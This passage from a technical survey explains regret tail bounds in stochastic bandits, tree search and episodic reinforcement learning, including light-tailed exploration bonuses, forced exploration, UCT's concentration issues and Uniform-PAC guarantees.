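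(s/Δ²) · (1 + log(1 + TΔ²/s)),

plus one. A slowly growing multiplier such as log log T therefore adds less regret than a logarithmic one. But it is only about 2.2 at T = 10,000, which makes the draws about 1.5 times as spread out as before, so luck would still have a large influence at that horizon.

### Stable sampling with a heavy tail

A stable algorithm can still have disastrous runs that are not exponentially rare. With a fixed gap, UCB is stable, but its regret has a 1/x tail. In a stuck run, it plays the worse arm about T/log T times as often as usual. Such runs have probability of only about 1/T, so they add about 1/log T to the average of |N(T)/n\*(T) − 1|. This contribution goes to zero as T grows, so even the stronger form of stability allows them.

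The stability proofs also exclude events far more common than a stuck run. Khamaru and Zhang show that all the averages stay close to their means with probability at least 1 − 6/log T, which at T = 10,000 allows exceptions in up to 65% of runs.

An example from Han and colleagues shows how much typical and expected regret can differ in a stable algorithm. They replace UCB's √(2 log T) with the much smaller (log log T)^0.51. Play counts are still stable, and on a problem with fixed gaps typical regret is only of order (log log T)^1.02. Expected regret is at least of order log T, and the stuck-run calculation suggests that it is much larger. If the best arm's first reward is low enough, the arm's index falls below the worse arm's mean and, as under UCB-H, stays there until the end. The probability of this shrinks more slowly than any power of T, so expected regret grows faster than T^a for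 every a below 1, which means the algorithm is not consistent.

The wider draws that stabilise Thompson sampling probably make its tail lighter. Multiplying the posterior variance by a fixed number s has the same effect as assuming a reward variance s times larger. Fan and Glynn's formula for a wrongly assumed variance then gives a tail exponent of −s for Gaussian rewards. If the formula also held for a multiplier of log T, the probability of linear regret would be about exp(−(log T)²), or 10⁻³⁷ at T = 10,000. This is an extrapolation from fixed multipliers, not a theorem. The tail would still count as heavy under Simchi-Levi and colleagues' definition, because this probability falls more slowly than exp(−C·T^β) for every positive C and β.

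## Policies that make large regret exponentially unlikely

More exploration makes large regret rarer under UCB, but Simchi-Levi and colleagues proved that no consistent algorithm can have light-tailed regret. They then designed algorithms that are not consistent but keep worst-case expected regret near √T and have linear regret with probability only exp(−C√T).

### Consistency rules out a light tail

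The proof uses a change of measure like Fan and Glynn's. Take two Gaussian arms with variance 1. Arm 1 has mean 0.5, and arm 2 has mean 0 in one problem and 1 in the other. When arm 2's mean is 0, then for any β > 0, a consistent algorithm plays it fewer than T^β times with probability approaching 1 as T grows. Each of those plays adds (1 − 0)²/2 = 0.5 on average to the log-likelihood ratio between the two problems. The same runs therefore occur with probability at least about exp(−T^β/2) when arm 2's mean is 1. Arm 2 is then the better arm, so the algorithm loses 0.5 in nearly every round of those runs.

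Because this is true for every positive β, the probability of linear regret cannot fall as fast as exp(−C·T^β) for any fixed β > 0. A light tail requires it to fall at least that fast for some such β.

By the same argument, a lighter tail requires more plays of poor arms. If an algorithm plays arm 2 only ten times when that arm is poor, it abandons the arm with probability at least about exp(−5), or 0.7%, when the arm is good. To reduce this probability to exp(−√T), the algorithm must play a clearly worse arm about 2√T times. A worst-case optimal algorithm can do this because its regret may be of order √T on every problem, but a consistent algorithm cannot.

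### A bonus that shrinks as 1/n

For an arm with n plays, the standard exploration bonus is σ√(η log T / n), where η is a tuning constant. Simchi-Levi and colleagues replace it with

σ√(ηT log T) / n.

For the same η, this bonus is √(T/n) times the standard one, so it is much larger for an arm with few plays and shrinks faster as n grows. It also works with a much smaller η. The table compares the two bonuses for σ = 1 and T = 10,000, using UCB's usual η = 2 for the standard bonus and η = 0.01 for the new one.

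| Plays of the arm | Standard bonus | New bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.29 | 30.3 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 3.03 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

With these settings, the new bonus produces more exploration than the standard one during an arm's first 50 plays and less afterwards.

The numerator of the new bonus, A = σ√(ηT log T), is about 30 here. UCB with this bonus mostly stops playing a worse arm when A/n falls to about the gap Δ. This takes about A/Δ plays, and each adds Δ to the regret, so an ordinary run has regret of about A unless the gap is very small. Since A grows slightly faster than √T, the algorithm is not consistent. Unlike in explore-then-commit, the length of exploration depends on the rewards, and the expected regret is of order √(T log T) instead of T^(2/3).

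### Why a few bad rewards are not enough

Suppose the worse arm's index has settled at that arm's mean. The better arm can lose its turn after n plays only if its average is at least Δ + A/n too low. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², the probability of this is at most

exp(−n(Δ + A/n)² / (2σ²)).

Since (a + b)² is at least 4ab, the exponent has magnitude at least n · 4Δ(A/n) / (2σ²) = 2AΔ/σ². The number of plays cancels, so an unlucky start is no more dangerous than a long run of mildly poor rewards. A standard result on random walks gives the same bound, exp(−2AΔ/σ²), for the probability that the better arm's index ever falls this low.

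With A = 30 and a gap of 0.5, the bound is about exp(−30), or less than 1 in 10 trillion. On the same problem, UCB with the standard bonus gets stuck in about 1 run in 700,000. The most likely failure under UCB can take just one reward of about −4.3, while with the new bonus it requires the better arm to average one point below its mean over about 60 plays.

With the standard bonus, the number of plays does not cancel. The exponent is

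(√(η log T) + Δ√n/σ)² / 2,

which is smallest after one play, when it is roughly (η/2) log T for large T. This gives a probability of about T^(−η/2), so the tail is polynomial for any constant η.

A run can lose x only if the gap is at least x/T, so the new bound implies that the chance of losing x by abandoning the better arm is at most about exp(−2Ax/(σ²T)) on every problem. When x is a fixed fraction of T, the exponent is of order √(T log T). As with KL-UCB, linear regret from overestimating the worse arm is even less likely, because its probability falls exponentially in T.

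Simchi-Levi and colleagues' own proof for successive elimination allows for errors in both averages. If the algorithm removes the better of two arms after n passes, one or both averages must be wrong by at least Δ/2 + A/n. The same inequality then gives an exponent of AΔ/σ², and summing the probabilities over all possible n multiplies the bound by at most T.

### The proven rates

For successive elimination on two arms with η of at least 4, Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most of order √(T log T) on the hardest problem. For any a with 1/2 < a ≤ 1, the probability that regret exceeds a fixed multiple of T^a is at most exp(−C·T^(a − 1/2)) for some constant C. Setting a = 1 gives the exp(−C√T) bound for linear regret.

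They also prove that no worst-case optimal algorithm can improve the power of T in this exponent. For linear regret, this follows from the regret that exploration adds, as described above. An algorithm with regret of about √T on a problem with a gap of 0.5 plays the worse arm about 2√T times, which yields only about √T of evidence. For smaller regret, of order T^a, they use the same argument with gaps of order T^(a − 1).

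The constants in the bounds are loose. With two arms, σ = 1, η = 4 and T = 10,000, the explicit bound on the probability that regret reaches 5,000 is above 1, so it provides no information. With T = 1,000,000, the corresponding bound for a regret of 500,000 is about 10⁻⁹⁴.

The design tolerates errors in σ because the power of T in the exponent does not depend on η. Using a σ that is too small has the same effect as using the right σ with a smaller η, so expected regret stays of order √(T log T) and the tail stays light. In the example with A = 30 and a gap of 0.5, doubling the true variance raises the bound on the probability of a stuck run to about exp(−15), or 3 in 10 million. For UCB with the same error, the earlier estimate was between 4 and 11 in 10,000. The standard bonus is also much more sensitive to η. If η is too small, UCB's expected regret on a problem with a gap of 1 grows at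 least as fast as T^(1 − 2η), up to logarithmic factors.

### More arms and an unknown horizon

For K arms, the same bonus gives expected regret of order K√(T log T), which is √K times larger than necessary. At least one of the worse arms gets at most about T/K plays, so its bonus is at least √K times the standard one. Simchi-Levi and colleagues correct this by dividing the bonus by √K. Expected regret then falls to order √(KT log T), and the probability that regret exceeds x is at most about exp(−C·x/√(KT)) when x is well above that level.

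If the horizon is unknown, they replace T with the current round t and use

σ√(ηt log(Kt) / K) / n.

UCB with this bonus provably achieves the same rates. Successive elimination would not work, because the bonus is small in early rounds and the algorithm may permanently remove the best arm before the bonus has grown. UCB avoids this problem because it never removes an arm.

In the earlier Bernoulli example with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, thirteen initial failures of the better arm kept KL-UCB from playing it again until about round 8,200. With the new bonus (σ = 1/2, η = 1), the policy plays the arm again before round 100. The wait now grows roughly with the square of the number of failures instead of doubling with each one, so a delay until round 8,200 would require nearly 200 failures in a row.

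### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit, playing one action provides evidence about others, so the number of plays no longer measures how much an algorithm knows about an action. The usual substitute is

z = aᵀV⁻¹a,

where a is the action's vector and V is the identity matrix plus the sum of aaᵀ over all past actions. If the available actions are perpendicular vectors of length 1, z equals 1/(n + 1) for an action with n plays. Otherwise, z also falls when the algorithm plays similar actions.

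Standard bonuses are proportional to √z, in line with 1/√n. In d dimensions, Simchi-Levi and colleagues use

zσ√(ηt/d) + √(dz).

The first term corresponds to the new 1/n bonus. The second is necessary because, if σ is small, the first may provide too little exploration at the start, and the algorithm could then keep choosing a poor action. The available actions can change from round to round and can form a continuous set.

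The bound on expected regret is still of order √T up to logarithmic factors, but it is about √d · log T times the standard bound of d√T log T. The regret also has a light tail, although the proven bound on the tail is useful only for extremely long runs. With d = 10 and σ = η = 1, the bound on the probability of losing half a point per round falls below 1 only at about 500 billion rounds. In each round the algorithm also has to maximise a convex function over the available actions, which can be intractable unless there are few enough actions to check one by one.

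### Simulations over 500 rounds

Simchi-Levi and colleagues compared the old and new bonuses on Gaussian arms with σ = 1 and a horizon of T = 500, using 5,000 runs per setting. They set κ = σ√η to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. They also ran Thompson sampling with an assumed noise standard deviation of κ.

In the first experiment, two arms had means of 0.2 and 0.8, and always playing the better arm would earn 400 on average. Standard UCB earned 349.7 with κ = 0.1 and 390.2 with κ = 0.8. If nearly all of the shortfall at κ = 0.1 came from runs stuck on the worse arm, which lose 300 each, about one run in six got stuck. Histograms of total reward showed many standard UCB runs near 100, the average reward from always playing the worse arm. UCB with the new bonus earned 393.3 with κ = 0.1, and almost none of its runs ended with a low reward.

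The second experiment had four arms with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average regret in the table is 400 minus the average reward.

| Algorithm | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.4 | κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive elimination, standard bonus | 107 | 88 | 48 | 83 |
| UCB, standard bonus | 61 | 51 | 40 | 31 |
| Thompson sampling | 59 | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| Successive elimination, new bonus | 38 | 66 | 116 | 148 |
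| UCB, new bonus | 29 | 39 | 61 | 90 |
| UCB, new bonus, horizon unknown | 31 | 40 | 64 | 94 |

The new bonus does best with the smallest κ, while standard UCB does best with the largest. At their best settings, the two versions of UCB have almost the same average regret. With κ = 0.8, successive elimination with the new bonus barely beats choosing arms at random, which would give a regret of 150. Simchi-Levi and colleagues attribute the poor results at large κ to the missing division by √K.

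These experiments test tolerance to poor tuning more than they compare the new bonus with a well-tuned standard one. For σ = 1, UCB's usual bonus corresponds to κ = √2, so every standard version in the table explores too little. Many of the stuck runs in the histograms therefore come from underestimating the noise and would be much rarer with the usual setting.

### How average regret limits the tail

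Many policies have expected regret on easy problems that grows faster than log T but slower than √T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) worked out the lightest possible regret tail for each of them in *Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* and a longer version, *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*. Suppose expected regret grows at most as T^α on the hardest problem and as T^β on each fixed problem, where α is at least 1/2 and β is between 0 and α. The table gives the best possible order of −log P(R(T) > x) for x well above the expected regret. These growth rates and the table ignore logarithmic factors.

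| Problem | Horizon known | Horizon unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest for each T | the smaller of x/T^(1−α) and T^β | the smaller of x/T^(1−α) and x^β |
| Fixed | T^β | x^β |

For linear regret, every entry reduces to T^β. How rare linear regret can be therefore depends on β, which describes how fast regret grows on fixed problems, while α matters only for smaller losses. The 2022 design corresponds to α = β = 1/2.

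*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* proves the lower bound behind the table by comparing two problems. It shows that −log P(R(T) > x) on one problem is at most a constant times the expected regret on a second problem, in which the first problem's best arm is the worse one. An algorithm can therefore make large regret on the first problem rarer only by incurring more expected regret on the second.

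To achieve these rates with a known horizon, the paper uses successive elimination with the smaller of two bonuses:

η₁(T/K)^α √(log T) / n and η₂√(T^β log T / n).

The second bonus is the standard one multiplied by T^(β/2), so T^β corresponds to Fan and Glynn's factor of 1 + b but grows with the horizon. When T = 10,000 and β = 0.25, T^β is 10. For Gaussian arms with variance 1 and a gap of 0.5, using this bonus alone would then raise ordinary regret from 37 to about 370 and reduce the probability of linear regret from about T⁻¹ to about T⁻¹⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. On the hardest problem, however, its regret would be of order T^((1+β)/2). After enough plays, the first bonus applies instead and reduces this to order T^α if α is less than (1+β)/2.

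An algorithm that doesn't know the horizon T is more likely to incur regret of intermediate size. For example, with T = 1,000,000 and β = 1/2, let P be the probability that regret reaches 10,000 on a fixed problem. An algorithm that knows T can explore enough from the start to make −log P of order 1,000. One that doesn't know T explores much less in the early rounds, so −log P is only of order 100. This disadvantage disappears for regret proportional to T.

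The original abstract says the disadvantage also disappears on the hardest problem. This is true when x/T^(1−α) is the smaller term in both columns of the table, but not always. For example, with α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and the same T and x, the best order is 10 if the horizon is known and about 6 if it is not.

The paper also allows all arms' rewards to move up and down together, as sales at every price might on a busy day. Each reward includes a baseline between 0 and B that is the same for every arm but can change arbitrarily from round to round. Successive elimination still works if it plays the remaining arms in a new random order on each pass, so that no arm systematically gets the better rounds. The tail bounds are weaker, however. When B and σ both equal 1, their exponents are 4/9 of their values without a baseline. The method needs a known horizon, and the paper leaves the case of an unknown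 horizon open.

### One policy for every failure probability

UCB can guarantee a regret bound with probability 1 − δ, but only for a δ chosen before the run. In section 17.1 of their 2020 textbook, Lattimore and Szepesvári ask whether one policy could work for every δ at once. For K arms with sub-Gaussian noise of variance proxy 1, the probability that its regret exceeds a constant times √(KT) log(1/δ) would have to be at most δ, for every δ and on every problem.

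Simchi-Levi and colleagues answer this in part. The regret of their K-armed policy exceeds a multiple of

√(KT) · log(T/δ) / √(log T)

with probability at most δ, for every δ. At T = 10,000 and ignoring constants, the factor multiplying √(KT) is 3.3 for δ = 0.5, whereas the question asks for 0.7. For δ = 0.01, both are about 4.6, and for δ = 10⁻⁶ the policy's factor is 7.6 against 13.8. The answer therefore falls short only for fairly large δ, where the bound still contains the √(log T) of the policy's expected regret.

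A similar guarantee already existed for adversarial bandits, in which an opponent can choose any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. In 2015, Neu analysed EXP3-IX, which estimates each arm's total reward and plays arms with probabilities that increase exponentially with these estimates. According to Simchi-Levi and colleagues, its regret exceeds a constant multiple of √(KT) log(K/δ)/√(log K) with probability at most δ, for every δ, and this bound has no log T factor.

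Independent rewards between 0 and 1, such as clicks, are a special case of adversarial rewards, so the bound applies to them. Solving it for δ shows that the probability of linear regret is at most about K·exp(−C√(T log K / K)). This tail is light, so EXP3-IX cannot be consistent on such problems either.

The guarantee does not carry over directly to Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. An experimenter could choose a range that contains all T rewards with high probability and rescale them, but the width of this range has to grow with √(log(T/δ)), so she would again have to choose δ in advance. The regret bound would also grow as (log(1/δ))^(3/2) instead of log(1/δ).

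### What the light tail costs on easy problems

The table compares the standard UCB bonus with the new one for two Gaussian arms with variance 1 and a gap of 0.5, again using η = 0.01. The figures for stuck runs are the earlier estimates for standard UCB and the bound exp(−2AΔ/σ²) for the new bonus.

| Horizon | Ordinary regret, UCB | Ordinary regret, new bonus | Stuck runs, UCB | Stuck runs, new bonus |
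|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 37 | 30 | 1 in 700,000 | under 1 in 10 trillion |
| 10⁸ | 74 | 4,290 | 3 in 100 billion | under 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰ |

At 10,000 rounds, the new bonus does better on both counts, but only because η is small and the gap is large. If the gap is 0.05, a rough calculation suggests that in 2% or 3% of runs, UCB with the new bonus plays the worse arm most of the time and incurs regret of nearly 500. Standard UCB does so in fewer than 1% of runs. Raising η to 1 makes such runs very rare, but when the gap is 0.5, it raises ordinary regret to nearly 300.

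Over 100 million rounds, the new bonus adds about 4,200 to the regret of every run. It prevents stuck runs, which would each have a regret of 50 million, but these are so rare under UCB that they add less than 0.01 to its average regret. An experimenter who trusts her noise model would therefore gain almost nothing from preventing them. Even if the true variance were twice what she assumed, stuck runs would add at most about 195 to UCB's average regret.

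Few applications need a failure probability that falls as quickly as exp(−√T). If an experimenter accepts one failure in 10¹² runs and cares only about gaps of at least 0.5, she can fix A at 28 for every horizon, because exp(−2 × 28 × 0.5) is about 10⁻¹². Ordinary regret is then about 28 however long the run lasts. By the change-of-measure argument, this regret is close to the least possible, because a failure rate of 10⁻¹² requires about 55 plays of an arm that is 0.5 worse than the other, and those plays add about 28 to the regret.

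This shortcut fails if the gap may be smaller. With A fixed at 28 and a gap of 0.05, the algorithm abandons the better arm in about 3% of runs, regardless of their length, so expected regret grows linearly with T. In the 2022 design, A has to grow with √T because the algorithm must keep regret near √T on every problem, including those with gaps close to 1/√T.

### Forced exploration without a noise model

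Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, studied a compromise that gives up less, for experimenters who don't know the scale of the rewards. If any arm has had fewer than g(t) plays by round t, where g is a chosen schedule, their EL-F algorithm plays one of those arms. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the highest index, which it calculates from the observed rewards alone.

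The index uses empirical likelihood, a statistical method that reweights the observed rewards instead of assuming a distribution for them. An arm's index is the highest average that a limited reweighting of its past rewards can produce. The index cannot exceed the arm's highest reward so far, so without forced plays the algorithm could permanently abandon the best arm after low early rewards. Suppose one arm always pays 1, and the other pays 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The second arm has a mean of 2, but in 90% of runs its first reward is 0. Its index is then 0, below the first arm's index of 1, so without forced plays the algorithm would never try it again.

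If g grows faster than log t, expected regret is at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant that depends on the problem. This bound holds for all rewards whose tails fall at least exponentially, and the algorithm does not need to know their scale. The probability that regret exceeds the amount due to forced plays by more than x falls roughly as exp(−C·g(x)). With g(t) = log² t, this probability falls faster than any power of x, but the tail is still heavy by Simchi-Levi and colleagues' definition. With g proportional to t^β, the bounds match the best tradeoff between expected regret and its tail for a fixed problem and an unknown horizon.

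For schedules like log² t, Gupta and colleagues also find the exact exponent for two Gaussian arms with the same variance. The probability of linear regret is about

exp(−g(T)Δ² / (2σ²)).

This is roughly the chance that the better arm's observed average is Δ too low after g(T) plays. They prove that no algorithm that meets the same limit on expected regret for every such pair of arms can improve this exponent.

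At ordinary horizons, forced exploration can be riskier than a correctly specified UCB. One schedule tested in experiments, g(t) = log² t / K, forces about 42 plays of each arm by round 10,000 when there are two arms. With a gap of 0.5 and variance 1, the better arm's average after 42 plays is below the other arm's mean in about 6 runs in 10,000. UCB gets stuck on the worse arm several hundred times less often, but it requires knowing the variance.

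Gupta and colleagues ran each algorithm 1,024 times on each of six problems, for 10,000 rounds per run. R-UCB, the algorithm of Ashutosh and colleagues for unknown noise, had the lowest median regret on four of the six, but its average regret was much higher because of occasional very bad runs. For EL-F, changing the schedule from log t · log log t / K to log² t / K made high-regret runs less frequent and lowered average regret on the harder problems. On the easier ones, it increased the regret from exploration. Allowing a larger reweighting in the index also lowered average regret on the harder problems, but usually raised the median.

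## Regret tails in tree search and reinforcement learning

In most of reinforcement learning, unlike in bandit problems, an action affects which choices come next. The standard model is the Markov decision process. In its episodic version, each episode starts in the same state and lasts H steps. At each step the learner takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the step, the current state and the action. The learner does not know the transition probabilities. A policy assigns an action to every state at every step, and its value is the expected total reward over an episode. The learner's regret in an episode is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy it used, and its total regret is the sum over K episodes (K no longer stands for the number of arms). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an episode adds at most H to the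 regret.

### A bandit inside a decision process

A bandit is a decision process with one state and one step per episode. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines consistency for a class of decision processes in the same way as for bandits. If the class includes ordinary bandit problems, a consistent algorithm is consistent on those problems too, so its regret cannot have a light tail on all of them. If the algorithm's expected regret is logarithmic throughout the class, the probability of linear regret on such a bandit falls no faster than a power of the number of episodes.

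This follows from the bandit theorems and is not a separate result about decision processes. It also holds when the learner knows all the rewards, as many theorems about episodic learning assume. Suppose the learner first chooses between two actions, which lead to a "success" state with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 and otherwise to a "failure" state. The second step gives a reward of 1 in the success state and 0 in the failure state. The learner knows the rewards but not these probabilities, so the problem is equivalent to the earlier Bernoulli bandit.

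For larger problems, the deduction shows only that some processes in the class have heavy-tailed regret. It does not show that all of them do, and it gives no exponent for a process with many states. More states mean more places where early bad luck can mislead the learner. But neglecting a good action adds little regret if the learner rarely visits that state or if another route is nearly as good.

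### Why tree search needs to know the tail

Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move in a game or planning problem by simulating many sequences of moves from the current position. The possible sequences form a tree, and at each node the program must decide which move to simulate next. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed UCT, which makes this decision by running a separate UCB algorithm at every node. The Go program AlphaGo and its successors use related forms of tree search.

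Each move at a node is an arm, and its reward is the outcome of the rest of the simulation. At the bottom of the tree, these rewards can be independent draws from a fixed distribution. Higher up, they depend on the choices of the bandits below, which are still learning. After n visits to a move, its total reward is n times its true value, minus the regret of the bandits below, plus noise. The tail of that regret therefore affects how large an exploration bonus the node above needs.

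UCB's logarithmic bonus relies on large errors in an average being exponentially rare. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the original analysis of UCT assumed this at every level of the tree. Its proof used a lemma that requires a form of independence the rewards in a tree lack. They also doubt that the assumption could be proved, because Audibert and his co-authors had found only polynomial concentration for UCB's regret in ordinary bandits.

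Suppose the average of n rewards from a move can be too low by more than z/√n with probability up to z^(−4). UCB1's bonus, √(2 log t / n), corresponds to z = 4.3 when the node has had t = 10,000 visits, so it could be too small with probability about 0.3%. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits this probability to 10⁻¹⁶. The z^(−4) bound also falls only as a power of log t, so the number of failures it allows grows almost in proportion to t. This invalidates the proof, but it doesn't show that UCT itself fails.

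### A larger bonus at every level

Shah and colleagues replace the logarithm with a power of t. In the main case of their theorem, they assume that the total of n rewards from an arm differs from n times its long-run mean by more than z√n with probability at most

β / z^ξ,

where β and ξ are constants. For the bonus to fail with probability at most t^(−α), z must be β^(1/ξ) · t^(α/ξ). They set α = ξ/4, which gives a bonus of

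β^(1/ξ) · t^(1/4) / √n.

With this bonus, a node visits a worse move with gap Δ about √t/Δ² times, up to a constant. The resulting regret is of order √t, which is the same scale as the errors in the assumption. Shah and colleagues prove that the node's own total reward then satisfies the same kind of bound, with a new β and with ξ replaced by

ξ′ = ξ/4 − 1.

The node is itself an arm of the bandit one level up, so the argument can be repeated until it reaches the root.

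The proven exponent shrinks quickly toward the root. In a tree with five levels of choices, a ξ of 2,400 for the rewards at the bottom falls to 599, then 149, 36, 8 and finally about 1 at the root. The theorem requires α to exceed 2 at every level, so 2,400 is almost the smallest starting value that works. Each additional level multiplies that minimum by about four.

Independent bounded rewards satisfy the assumption for any ξ, but a larger ξ needs a larger β. For rewards between 0 and 1 and ξ = 2,400, Hoeffding's inequality gives a β^(1/ξ) of about 15. At a bottom node with 10,000 visits, the bonus for a move visited n times is then about 150/√n. This bonus stays above 1, the full range of the rewards, until n reaches about 22,000, so the node would still divide its visits almost evenly among its moves.

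For a fixed depth D, the expected error in the root's estimated value after N simulations is at most γ^D·ε₀ plus a term of order 1/√N, where γ is the discount factor per step and ε₀ is the largest error in the values the search assigns to positions at the bottom of the tree. Shah and colleagues thus prove, for the polynomial bonus, the convergence claimed for UCT in 2006. Their theorem requires deterministic transitions, as in chess or Go. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends the polynomial bounds to random transitions. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses a similar induction for a search that replaces the average with a power mean.

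All these results are upper bounds, so the true tail at the root may be lighter. In a single bandit with independent rewards between 0 and 1, a bonus of t^(1/4)/√n would produce a light tail. After n plays, the better arm is not played again until round x only if its average y is so low that n(μ₂ − y)² is at least √x, where μ₂ is the worse arm's mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most exp(−2√x) for each n. Nobody has proved a similar bound for the dependent rewards higher in a tree.

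AlphaGo Zero uses a bonus proportional to √t/n. Shah and colleagues note that this resembles their polynomial bonus more than UCT's logarithmic one. Apart from a logarithmic factor, AlphaGo Zero's bonus also has the same form as the light-tailed bonus that Simchi-Levi and colleagues introduced for bandits in 2022. However, their proof does not cover rewards that depend on other bandits.

### When the best move is at the end of a long branch

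Tree search can also fail without random bad luck. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes a tree with fixed rewards, the best of which is at the end of one long branch. With ten levels, the player can stop at the first node for a reward of 0.9, at the second for 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. Continuing at all ten nodes gives a reward of 1.

Until the search reaches the end of the branch, continuing from the first node has never paid more than 0.8, while stopping pays 0.9. UCT therefore continues only when the bonus for doing so is larger by at least 0.1. If it has continued n₁ times in n₀ simulations, this requires

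√(2 log n₀ / n₁) ≥ 0.1, or n₀ ≥ exp(n₁/200).

Visiting the second node 2,000 times takes at least 22,000 simulations, and visiting it 4,000 times takes at least 485 million. The same relation holds between visits to each later node on the branch and visits to its parent. For deep trees, the number of simulations before UCT first finds the reward of 1 is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the depth.

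The square-root form of the bonus, √(√t / n), reduces this to a double exponential. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proofs and extends the result to the rule used by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. For a tree of depth D, the paper's lower bound for the square-root bonus is 2 to the power 2^m simulations, where m is D − 2 − 4 log₂ D rounded down. At depth 30, this is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, although the full tree has only about a billion leaves. For AlphaZero's rule, with equal prior weights on the two moves and an exploration constant of 4, the bound reaches the same size at depth 20.

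Shah and colleagues' bonus also has this square-root form, apart from its constants. The two results are compatible because the 1/√N guarantee holds for a fixed depth, with a constant that can be enormous for a deep tree. In the chain example every run is slow, so it differs from a heavy tail. But as in a stuck bandit run, the algorithm collects too little evidence about a good option that looks poor at first.

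Coquelin and Munos propose two safer methods. The first multiplies the bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of levels remaining. With a chosen probability, its regret after N simulations is at most of order (1 + √2)^D · √N, up to logarithmic factors. At depth 20, the factor in front of √N is about 45 million. The second method, Flat-UCB, ignores the tree structure and treats all 2^D leaves as the arms of one bandit. With probability 1 − δ, its regret never exceeds a constant of order (2^D/Δ) · log(2^D/(Δ²δ)), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best leaf and a worse one. Unlike UCT, neither method can benefit when large parts of the tree have equal rewards.

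### What a high-probability bound leaves out

When the learner has to discover the transition probabilities by acting, the best-known regret bounds hold at a chosen confidence level. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduced UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). Before each episode, UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities from past visits, then works backwards from the last step. For every state and action, it adds the immediate reward, the estimated value of what follows and an exploration bonus, and caps the total at H. During the episode, it takes the action with the highest total in each state it reaches.

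In the simpler of two versions, the bonus after n visits to a state and action is 7HL/√n, where L = log(5SAT/δ), S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and T = HK is the total number of steps. With a slightly larger L, log(5HSAT/δ), Azar and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most

20H^(3/2) L√(SAK) + 250H²S²AL².

The second version bases its bonus on the estimated variance of the next state's value. For long runs, its regret bound matches the lower bound of order √(HSAT) up to logarithmic factors.

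These results describe growth rates and are not practical guarantees. With 10 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and δ = 0.01, the bound above falls below HK, the largest possible regret, only after about 2 billion episodes.

Like the bandit bounds for a preset δ, this bound does not limit regret in the runs it excludes, and the learner needs δ in advance to calculate its bonus. Setting δ = 1/T controls expected regret, because the excluded runs then add at most 1 to it, but the bound still allows linear regret with probability up to 1/T.

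If δ stays fixed as T grows, a high-probability bound allows linear expected regret. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves that an algorithm can satisfy such a bound and still have linear expected regret. For example, an algorithm that meets the bound with probability 1 − δ/2 can be modified so that, with probability δ/2, it uses the worst policy in every episode. The modified algorithm still meets the bound with probability at least 1 − δ, but its expected regret grows in proportion to T.

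### Counting mistakes at every accuracy

Regret also does not distinguish a few serious mistakes from many small ones. A regret of 100 could come from 100 patients who each lost 1 unit of benefit or from 10,000 who each lost 0.01. Dann and colleagues compare this to the difference between infrequent severe complications and frequent minor side effects. They instead count the episodes in which the policy's value is more than ε below the best possible value, and N(ε) denotes this count over an unlimited run.

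An older type of guarantee, called PAC for "probably approximately correct", limits N(ε), the number of episodes in which the algorithm's policy is more than ε worse than the best, for one chosen ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) must be below a polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the size of the problem. An algorithm can satisfy this and still lose ε/2 in every episode. Many PAC algorithms stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best.

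Dann and colleagues' Uniform-PAC guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, N(ε) stays below the polynomial limit for all positive ε in the same run. Serious mistakes then stop early and smaller ones later, so the policies converge to an optimal one. If the limit grows as 1/ε², the guarantee also implies, with the same probability, regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

UCBVI does not meet this standard because its bonus grows with log T. If T increases without limit, it keeps returning to every action in every state, including the worst ones. Dann and colleagues' UBEV algorithm instead uses confidence intervals of width

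√((2 log log n + log(18SAH/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of visits to that state and action at that step (log log n counts as zero for n below 3). The width depends only on n, so an action that looks clearly worse stays that way until the learner tries it again. UBEV is Uniform-PAC, and its number of ε-mistakes is at most of order S²AH⁴/ε² up to logarithmic factors.

But a Uniform-PAC algorithm cannot also keep expected regret sublinear on every problem. Dann and colleagues prove that for small enough ε, no algorithm can satisfy even the ordinary PAC guarantee and have sublinear expected regret on all two-armed Bernoulli bandits. As in the bandit lower bounds, an algorithm that plays poor arms only a limited number of times has a fixed positive probability of abandoning the better arm on some other problem, so its expected regret there is linear.

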